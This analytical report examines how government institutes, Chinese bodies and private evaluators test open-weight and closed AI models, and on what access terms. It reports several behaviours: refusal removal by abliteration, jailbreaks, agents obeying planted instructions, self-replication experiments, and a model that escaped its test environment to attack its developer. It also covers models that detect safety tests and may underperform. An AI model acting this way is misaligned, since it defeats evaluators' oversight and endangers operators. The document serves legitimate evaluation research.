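CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example. CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran the model on its own cloud servers without sending any queries to Z.ai, the Beijing company that made it. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check its set-up. Small choices in the set-up can affect scores. On mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without an answer format that Z.ai recommends.

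Published weights also make a test repeatable. A company can change or retire a closed model, but as AISI points out, a provider can't do this to weights that other people already hold. A second team can therefore run the same test on the same model a year later, though it may get a different score. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, while a joint British and American report later that month gave 24.4%. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the set-up or from chance.

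Outsiders can also change an open-weight model and study the result. They can train it further on dangerous material, or remove its refusals by editing the weights, a technique called abliteration. The developer of a closed model may give a few chosen evaluators a version without safeguards, but anyone with the skill and hardware can make such a version of an open model.

### What still stops outsiders

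The biggest models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, one of the types CAISI used for GLM-5.2. Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, is smaller, at 1.1 trillion parameters, but Amazon optimised it for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easy it would be at first to run the model on other hardware.

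Many evaluators avoid this problem by paying a company that hosts the model. At the prices AISI used, one full-length attempt at its simulated network attack costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the host decides which version to run and may add its own filters, and an evaluator who wants to alter the weights generally needs to control the hardware.

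Outsiders can download an open model, but it is harder for them to get what they need to test it well, such as a realistic network to attack or virologists to grade answers. Even UK AISI did no elicitation tailored to the open models in its July 2026 study, and it thinks its results slightly understate the models' capabilities. A small group with less experience could easily understate those capabilities by more.

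An open-weight model may be closed for its first days or weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes published their assessment on July 23, so they tested the model before anyone could download it. They ran only some of their tests because of how it was hosted. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, promising the weights by November 4 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This gap could be useful because it gives outsiders a short time to find a serious danger while the developer can still withhold the weights.

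### The government tests, from DeepSeek to Kimi

In September 2025, CAISI published its first large test of open-weight models, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

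Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to read the framing carefully, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Anyone can repeat part of the work using the public benchmarks.

The report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, published that December, was narrower, covering eight benchmarks of ability and a test of political censorship. Of the areas it tested, only cyber was close to a severe hazard. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but the gap between them differed on the two cyber tests. Both models scored 40.0% on Cybench's capture-the-flag puzzles, while on CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%.

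CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more believable because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores, and two of them used tasks that aren't public. Still, the only cyber benchmark was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and CAISI estimated the model's 32% score from a subset of them.

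The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 tested safeguards as well as ability. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated criminal purpose, it never refused. The nonprofit SaferAI also found no refusals on any offensive-cyber or dual-use biology task, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model seems to react more to openly criminal wording than to the danger of the task.

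CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese models. The test scored whether the model answered and in how much detail. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence about refusals and does not show whether GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon.

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the same month on 70 short cyber tasks and its simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on that attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't the strongest closed model of its time.

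The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports average ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models, which the institutes didn't name.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
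| Full exploits, out of 41 flaws | Not given | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 got about halfway through the network attack by number of steps, but probably less than halfway by difficulty, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. It did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if given initial access. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best in six or seven of ten attempts.

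Testing the American models without their system-level safeguards, the filters that operate outside the model, was the right way to compare ability, but it is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with each model. The public versions of the American models have those filters on, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Kimi K3, the weaker open model, could well be more useful to an attacker without special access.

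The most recent result also shows a smaller gap in ability. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) covers three new ranges with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

### Estimates of the lag

Several groups have estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, usually by comparing the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores.

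| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Five domains, weighted equally | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index of ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

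The three cyber-specific estimates of the lag all fall between four and seven months. UK AISI's estimate ranges from four months on short tasks to seven on simulated networks. CAISI estimates four months for GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months. UK AISI had found a lag of 6–10 months for most of 2025. By December 2026, it thought the gap had stayed broadly the same since July.

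CAISI's eight months is a different kind of figure, based on an ability score, a, for each model and a difficulty score, d, for each task. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)), so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts the scores to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

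Cyber counts for only a fifth of that score. DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far worse in abstract reasoning (46% against 79%) and on a private test of moving software between programming languages (44% against 78%). A model can be eight months behind on this mix of subjects but less far behind on short cyber tasks, where UK AISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at five months.

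The gap also depends on which model is tested. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI found it similar in general ability to a closed model about six months older. The eight-month figure described the best Chinese model that spring and was out of date by July.

However, Epoch AI estimates that open models' general lag has been four months since January 2026, shorter than its estimate for cyber, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are simply closer to the frontier in cyber than in general. Its index draws on different benchmarks, and open models may do better on well-known public tests than on private ones, as DeepSeek's did. A lag in months also depends on how fast closed models improve. If closed models stopped improving for three months, their lead in ability would shrink even if open models improved no faster than before.

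These estimates matter mostly to defenders. UK AISI treats the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Epoch AI's October test of GLM-5.3 gives an idea of what happens afterwards. The model turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

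### Do developers test their open models less?

Outsiders have good reason to test open-weight models more than closed ones. A company that finds a problem in a closed model can add a filter, ban users or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, so the decision to publish the weights depends almost entirely on what the model could do with its refusals removed.

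OpenAI took this approach before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model further on biology and cybersecurity to imitate what a capable attacker might do, and concluded that the altered version stayed below its High level. That is a more demanding test than most closed models get. Outsiders have given gpt-oss less attention. CAISI included it in its first two comparisons only as an American reference point, where it scored 49.5% on Cybench, ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking.

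Meta has been less consistent, publishing hazard scores for its open-weight Code World Model but none when it released Llama 4.

Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026. The main comparison table in the launch post (Amazon, 2026) has 12 benchmarks of coding, science and office work, none of which tests weapons knowledge or cyberattack skill. This is weak evidence about what Amazon tested internally, because a launch post is a sales document. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) published a separate evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model, covering weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. An equally detailed report on Ergo would be more valuable, because Amazon can't recall Ergo's weights now that they are public.

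Chinese developers vary too. Z.ai published no results of its own on cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights, partly by cutting hacking data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI found that the model still matched Mythos 5, which suggests that it kept a great deal of skill. The reduction may still have had an effect, since the model might have done better without it.

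These cases don't show that companies generally test open models less. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, none from mainland China. Any difference in testing between open and closed models could therefore come from differences between companies or countries. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of gpt-oss and also tested it carefully.

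### More tests or deeper ones?

Nobody has published a count of outside hazard tests that separates open-weight models from closed ones. Large collections of benchmark scores don't provide one, because they mostly cover ordinary skills.

Among the main public reports of three outside evaluators, 11 focus on open-weight models and 22 on closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI have together published eight on named open-weight models and seven on named closed ones, while METR has published three on open models and 15 on closed ones. These counts give only a partial answer, because they reflect the three bodies' priorities and partnerships as much as access to models, and they leave out universities, companies and most nonprofits.

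Some outside work on open models is also easy to miss. Amazon acted as a third-party evaluator of two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, when it ran them on its private coding tasks to compare them with Ergo. Ubicloud, a cloud company, wrote in July 2026 that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist", which is a little too strong given the government reports. Its own study of three such models found that their visible answers looked safe while their written reasoning contained the secret or forbidden material, a problem that a standard test would miss.

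Closed models are more clearly ahead in the depth of outside testing. Outsiders have tested several of them before release, sometimes with safeguards removed and with information from the developer about training or internal use. UK AISI tested successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one completed the range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range in three. UK AISI has also published alignment studies of several Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. The two institutes' reports on open models mainly cover cyber and general ability, and neither institute has published a comparable alignment study of a named open-weight model.

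Government evaluators have also made limited use of open weights. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, although it warns that people who run the model themselves can remove them. CAISI's refusal results are therefore a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. A more realistic test would remove the refusals, train the model further on the dangerous task and then measure how much it helps with that task. Outsiders can do this with an open model without anyone's consent, but they need the hardware, the specialists and a secure place to keep the modified model.

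## What do Chinese institutions test and publish?

Chinese research institutes have published broad tests of both American and Chinese models for severe risks. The companies that make China's leading models have published very little about such risks from their own models. Chinese rules require companies to test a chatbot before opening it to the public, but those tests mainly check for illegal or politically unacceptable answers, and the public rarely sees the results. Most of the published evidence on hazards from Chinese models seems to come from outsiders, in China and abroad, whereas developers supply most of it for American closed models.

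### Who does the testing

| Body | What it is | Main work on evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed lab that also builds models | Risk framework and technical reports on severe risks |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | Platform that monitors risks across many developers |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Government-affiliated think tank | Safety benchmark, with certificates for companies |
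| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed lab | FlagEval, a general platform for comparing models |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research institute with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences | ForesightSafety Bench |
| Fudan University | University | Experiments on self-replication |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing institutions | Meetings and international contacts |

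The association is China's nearest equivalent to the British and American institutes in diplomacy but not in testing, and it doesn't seem to have published any model tests of its own. Its founding members include BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Tsinghua University, according to Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backs it mainly to take part in global discussions. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door meeting on evaluation and standards, described in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

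The people who run tests also help write the national standards. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the AI safety group of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, and that one of the group's vice-chairs comes from CAICT. This makes it easier for their methods to become official standards, but the same few people may also judge both the models and the tests.

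### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia wrote a risk framework, which the laboratory then applied to 18 models from seven developers. Eight of the models came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) sorts the results into three zones. Green means routine deployment is acceptable, and yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Red means the developer should stop, but no model reached that zone.

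| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | All models below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
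| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

The report covers more kinds of risk than most Western system cards did at the time, and none of the 18 models was the laboratory's own. But it left out the strongest American models of that spring, testing o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reassuring result on cyberattack is therefore weak evidence about even the frontier models of 2025, and no evidence about models from late 2026.

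The zones also don't suit the 13 of 18 models that were open-weight. People already had copies, so nobody could have placed these models under "controlled deployment", whatever the tests found.

A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas. It includes harder cyberattack scenarios, tests of whether one model can persuade another, and a study of how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. It also tests ways to reduce the risks. The five areas do not include biology, chemistry or collusion. The omission of biology and chemistry is unfortunate because the laboratory had been least sure of its answer there, and had written that it needed more detailed threat modelling before making further claims.

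### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia's platform is closer to an ongoing comparison of developers. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* lists nine families of benchmarks, and researchers outside China wrote eight of them.

| Benchmark | Written by | Result |
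|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cyber questions | Center for AI Safety and others | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploits | Meta | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Cybench | Stanford | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-bench | Igor Ivanov | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, cloning | FutureHouse | Two models beat human experts |
| SciKnowEval | Zhejiang University | 40% of models refused over 80% of harmful biology prompts |
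| SOSBench, biology | University of Washington and others | 15% of models refused over 80% of harmful prompts |
| StrongREJECT | Berkeley | 40% of models scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Four models scored above 80 for honesty |

Concordia gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index. In a year, the highest risk index rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattack and 17% for chemistry. The indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low. Those of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in the three misuse areas, while that of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Concordia deserves credit for publishing a ranking in which American models came out safest.

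The GPT and Claude models were also among the most capable, so the index evidently gives safeguards a lot of weight. That weighting makes sense for a closed model, but it probably understates the danger of an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals that led to its good safety score.

The capability scores may be too low as well. Concordia's highest score on Cybench was 40.0, even though the models it tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI got 49.5% from gpt-oss, a weaker OpenAI model from the same summer. They may have used different subsets of the challenges, but the most likely explanation is that Concordia put less effort into elicitation, which is hard to avoid when a small organisation runs so many tests on so many models.

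Concordia has continued to run the platform. AI Safety in China (2026) lists a report for the first quarter of 2026, which found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July and then reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. The change of version could explain some of that increase.

### Tests that began in China

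Fudan University's self-replication experiments are the best-known original Chinese work on severe risks. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues told two open-weight models to copy themselves and gave them the tools to do it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a separate working copy in 90% of trials, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did so in 50%.

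Shanghai AI Laboratory tested both of these models seven months later and reported that only certain reasoning models left the green zone for self-replication. Neither of these two models is a reasoning model, so two Chinese groups gave the same models opposite ratings. I don't read this as a dispute about what the models can do.

To pass Fudan's test, a model had to make a copy of itself on the machine it was already using, with nobody trying to stop it, whereas the Shanghai test requires a copy on other machines.

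The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has built its own benchmark, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents as a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory's simulation of fraud by groups of agents also appears to be original. But much of what these institutions use is also used abroad. The laboratory runs some of its tests on UK AISI's Inspect software, and its definition of dishonesty matches the one in MASK.

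When Chinese institutions borrow Western tests, readers can compare Chinese and Western results on the same test, but any gaps in those tests carry over to the Chinese evaluations.

### CAICT's certificates

CAICT has tested Chinese models regularly since April 2024 with an industry alliance that brings in companies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, compared CAICT's benchmark with two other Chinese safety benchmarks in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and judged that it clearly stood out for its regular updates.

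CAICT's most informative published result is from July 2025, when it graded the risk of 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated one as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Ding notes that CAICT anonymizes most of its other results. For example, it reports that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack. That could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, so the figure is of little use to anyone choosing a model. UK AISI's Trends Report has the same weakness.

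For the 2026 round, companies registered for tests in June and July, and CAICT was then to issue certificates and publicise the results. The categories include smartphones, development platforms and coding tools. The tests mostly concern product security rather than whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### What the rules require

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and its official use also covers content security. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive categories", and classed this as a new content security risk. A Chinese "safety" result may therefore have nothing to do with severe harm.

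The required tests follow this wider meaning. Under rules in force since 2023, companies must assess generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the Chinese public. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) set out how. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion of the state and obscenity to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer.

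The last requirement is a sensible check on models that refuse everything. But the scoring measures whether answers are acceptable, so a model could pass while being very good at finding software flaws. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research showing that the technical standards treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk.

Regulators have started to pay more attention to severe risks. According to AI Safety in China, an October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law commits the government to better monitoring and evaluation of AI risks. TC260 issued a third version of its broader safety framework in 2026. But in an interview summarised by Ding, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

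### 31 results from 857 releases

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results on 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 models (3.6%) had a published result that the researchers could match to a specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models (1.1%) had such a result by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no result tied to the model.

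The count covers 857 releases from nine companies since 2021, when few companies anywhere published such results, and it must include many small or specialised models. A count of flagship models since 2025 might give a higher share, but the share would have to be much higher to change the conclusion. Results published after launch also come too late to inform the decision to release an open-weight model.

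A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests. Any company that offers a public chatbot in China has had to run the content tests, and it files the assessment with regulators instead of publishing it. Some companies have clearly run hazard tests too. Moonshot, for example, set out to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill, so it must have measured that skill.

MiniMax has disclosed more of what it found. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports from the company's account that its new model M4 broke published cryptographic schemes with no previously reported breaks and found serious, unknown flaws in widely used software. M4 also linked flaws together to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company restricted some capabilities in the public version and plans to offer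 them separately to selected Chinese research institutions. Ma's newspaper, the state-run *Global Times*, presents this as evidence of responsibility. The findings are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe, but without scores or methods outsiders can't tell how much capability the restrictions removed.

Private tests may well have improved decisions inside these companies, but they don't help a hospital in Brazil or a bank in South Korea judge a model it is downloading.

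### Criticism and the Chinese reply

Critics outside China say that its companies have put capability first. Clement Neo, co-founder of Neo Research, argues this in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, which is about models that notice a test and adjust their behaviour. In Neo's own figures, a US model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had the highest rate of test awareness, at nearly 80%, but Neo argues that Anthropic has at least invested heavily in research on the problem.

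The Republican chairs of two US House committees are harsher and want to limit American use of Chinese models. They mostly criticise the models rather than the Chinese institutes that test them. The House Homeland Security Committee report warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

Concordia and Z.ai give the fullest reply in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They argue that open weights are themselves a form of transparency, since outside researchers can check a developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. They also accept that developers lose control of published weights, so they want the capability thresholds for action before release to be more conservative than those for closed models.

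This is a better position than pointing to openness, because an outside test of published weights can warn users but can't prevent the release. Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai, which published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber ability or safeguards. Z.ai's next major release will be a fair test of how seriously the company takes the framework. Concordia's position is also slightly delicate, because it now writes guidance with a developer in the market it monitors.

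According to Ma, DeepSeek published its own risk policy around the start of December 2026, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

### Talks with the United States

In May 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up an AI dialogue, ending a two-year gap in formal talks on AI risk. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects Chinese views from that week. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wanted both sides to share evaluation and red-teaming methods, but warned that China would not accept frameworks the United States had defined alone.

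Zhou Bowen had already gone further in March, when he suggested that countries explore recognizing each other's evaluation results. A World Internet Conference report has proposed shared testing tools and platforms, according to AI Safety in China.

The September summit in Washington produced a commitment to further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

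The leaders met again in Shenzhen the following week. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump also rejected global AI regulation that week, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither government has announced a joint test of a model.

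The US and China could exchange testing methods fairly easily, since they already use much of the same software and many of the same benchmarks. Recognising each other's results would require far more trust, particularly while CAISI's published work concentrates on Chinese models. As a possible middle course, CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each download the same open-weight model, run an agreed test and compare scores, without either side handing over a secret model or a classified question.

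## On what terms do outsiders test closed models, and who pays them?

The developer of a closed model decides which outsiders may test it before release, for how long, and what they may publish. In mid-2026, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind reported giving any outside evaluator more than three weeks with its newest flagship model before release. Both had the final say over how their own system cards described the results. Companies pay many of these evaluators, though METR and the government institutes take no payment. Since October, a few outsiders have worked inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's.

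### What each level of access can show

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into four levels.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | The public product, with its filters on | What ordinary users can get from the model, once they already have it |
| Black-box | Prompts and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or a version that doesn't refuse | The model can do at least this much |
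| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and the ability to train the model further | A closer estimate of ability, including skills that safety training had hidden |
| White-box | A full view of the model's internal workings, and the ability to alter them | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that no prompt brought out |

The level of access matters most when a model fails a dangerous task. An evaluator with black-box access often can't tell whether the model lacked the ability, needed a better prompt or underperformed deliberately. If the model completes the task, any level of access is enough to show that it can.

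OpenAI has shared its models' written reasoning with METR and Apollo Research since GPT-5. This reasoning can reveal things that a model's answers don't, as it did when Apollo tested GPT-5.5. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities, and the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained clear signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

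Grey-box access helps evaluators detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "Yes" instead of a refusal. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing only refusals, but one who can see the model's output probabilities can read the 1% from a single attempt.

Deeper access also gives outsiders more information that they could leak. Word probabilities, for example, can reveal a model's size and some of its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. They suggest white-box access mainly for models with a sharp jump in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the results.

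Evaluators also need time and information. With three weeks or less, they can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. The information can be as simple as a yes or no. For one of METR's evaluations, OpenAI attested that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement takes little effort and reveals no secrets, but METR had to trust that it was true.

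### The terms, company by company

The Future of Life Institute compared the terms of outside testing in late 2025 and again in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3. Both comparisons rely on system cards and companies' survey answers, so they mostly reflect what the companies say about themselves.

| Developer | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5: UK AISI and Apollo, with early versions | Opus 4.7: UK AISI, with early versions |
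| OpenAI | GPT-5: nine named groups; 2–3 weeks; a version that doesn't refuse | GPT-5.5: at least five named groups; 2–3 weeks; a version that doesn't refuse |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unnamed groups; 3–5 weeks; filters off | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis; 2–3 weeks; filters off |
| Meta | Llama 4: none mentioned | Muse Spark: eight named groups; a version that doesn't refuse |
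| xAI | Grok 4: unnamed groups; over 5 weeks; a version that doesn't refuse | Grok 4.1: none specified |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: CAICT, on general safety; a version that doesn't refuse | GLM-5: none commissioned |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The times are the longest that any evaluator had, so other evaluators may have had much less. Meta improved the most, judging by what was reported. xAI seems to have got worse, but it didn't answer the 2026 survey, so it may have commissioned tests that it didn't report.

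Google DeepMind's terms are weaker than they appear. It turned off the external filters for its evaluators, but a model trained to refuse will still refuse without them. OpenAI and Meta supplied versions without refusal training, which allow a better test of ability. Google DeepMind also told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the model card didn't mention them.

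Outside tests done before a model's public release can also come late. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company, whereas Meta's outside tests came before broad internal use. An outside warning about GPT-5.5 could still have protected the public, but it would have been too late to stop OpenAI's staff from relying on the model.

Evaluators also have to protect their test questions, because a developer that stores them could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. Google DeepMind says it doesn't log outsiders' tests. OpenAI offers the same on request, when technically feasible.

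### Who approves what the public reads

OpenAI describes its publication terms in the most detail. Evaluators who test a released model on their own can publish without asking. Pre-release results fall under a non-disclosure agreement, and evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them. In its system cards, OpenAI prints excerpts agreed with the evaluator or writes its own summary, which it first shows to the evaluator to check the facts. Some findings, including those from some government tests, stay private because the evaluator prefers it.

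Anthropic lets evaluators publish after it reviews and possibly redacts their text, and it also writes its own summary. Google DeepMind writes high-level summaries. Meta's terms are not public. The survey also included a stricter option, committing in advance to reproduce an independently written report without redactions, but no company chose it.

These rules have legitimate purposes, since a report on an unreleased model can contain trade secrets or instructions for getting past the model's safeguards. But readers can't see whether a cut changed the report's message. METR therefore states at the top of its reports whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. This helps, though readers still depend on METR's judgement of what was important.

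Most of this work tests the model and doesn't check the developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates three purposes of outside assessment: confirming that the developer's work was sound, testing the model by different methods, and adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Outsiders hired for the third purpose help the developer more than they check it. Meta's eight groups include several of this kind, such as firms that helped it model biological threats and design experiments, so Muse Spark had fewer than eight independent checks.

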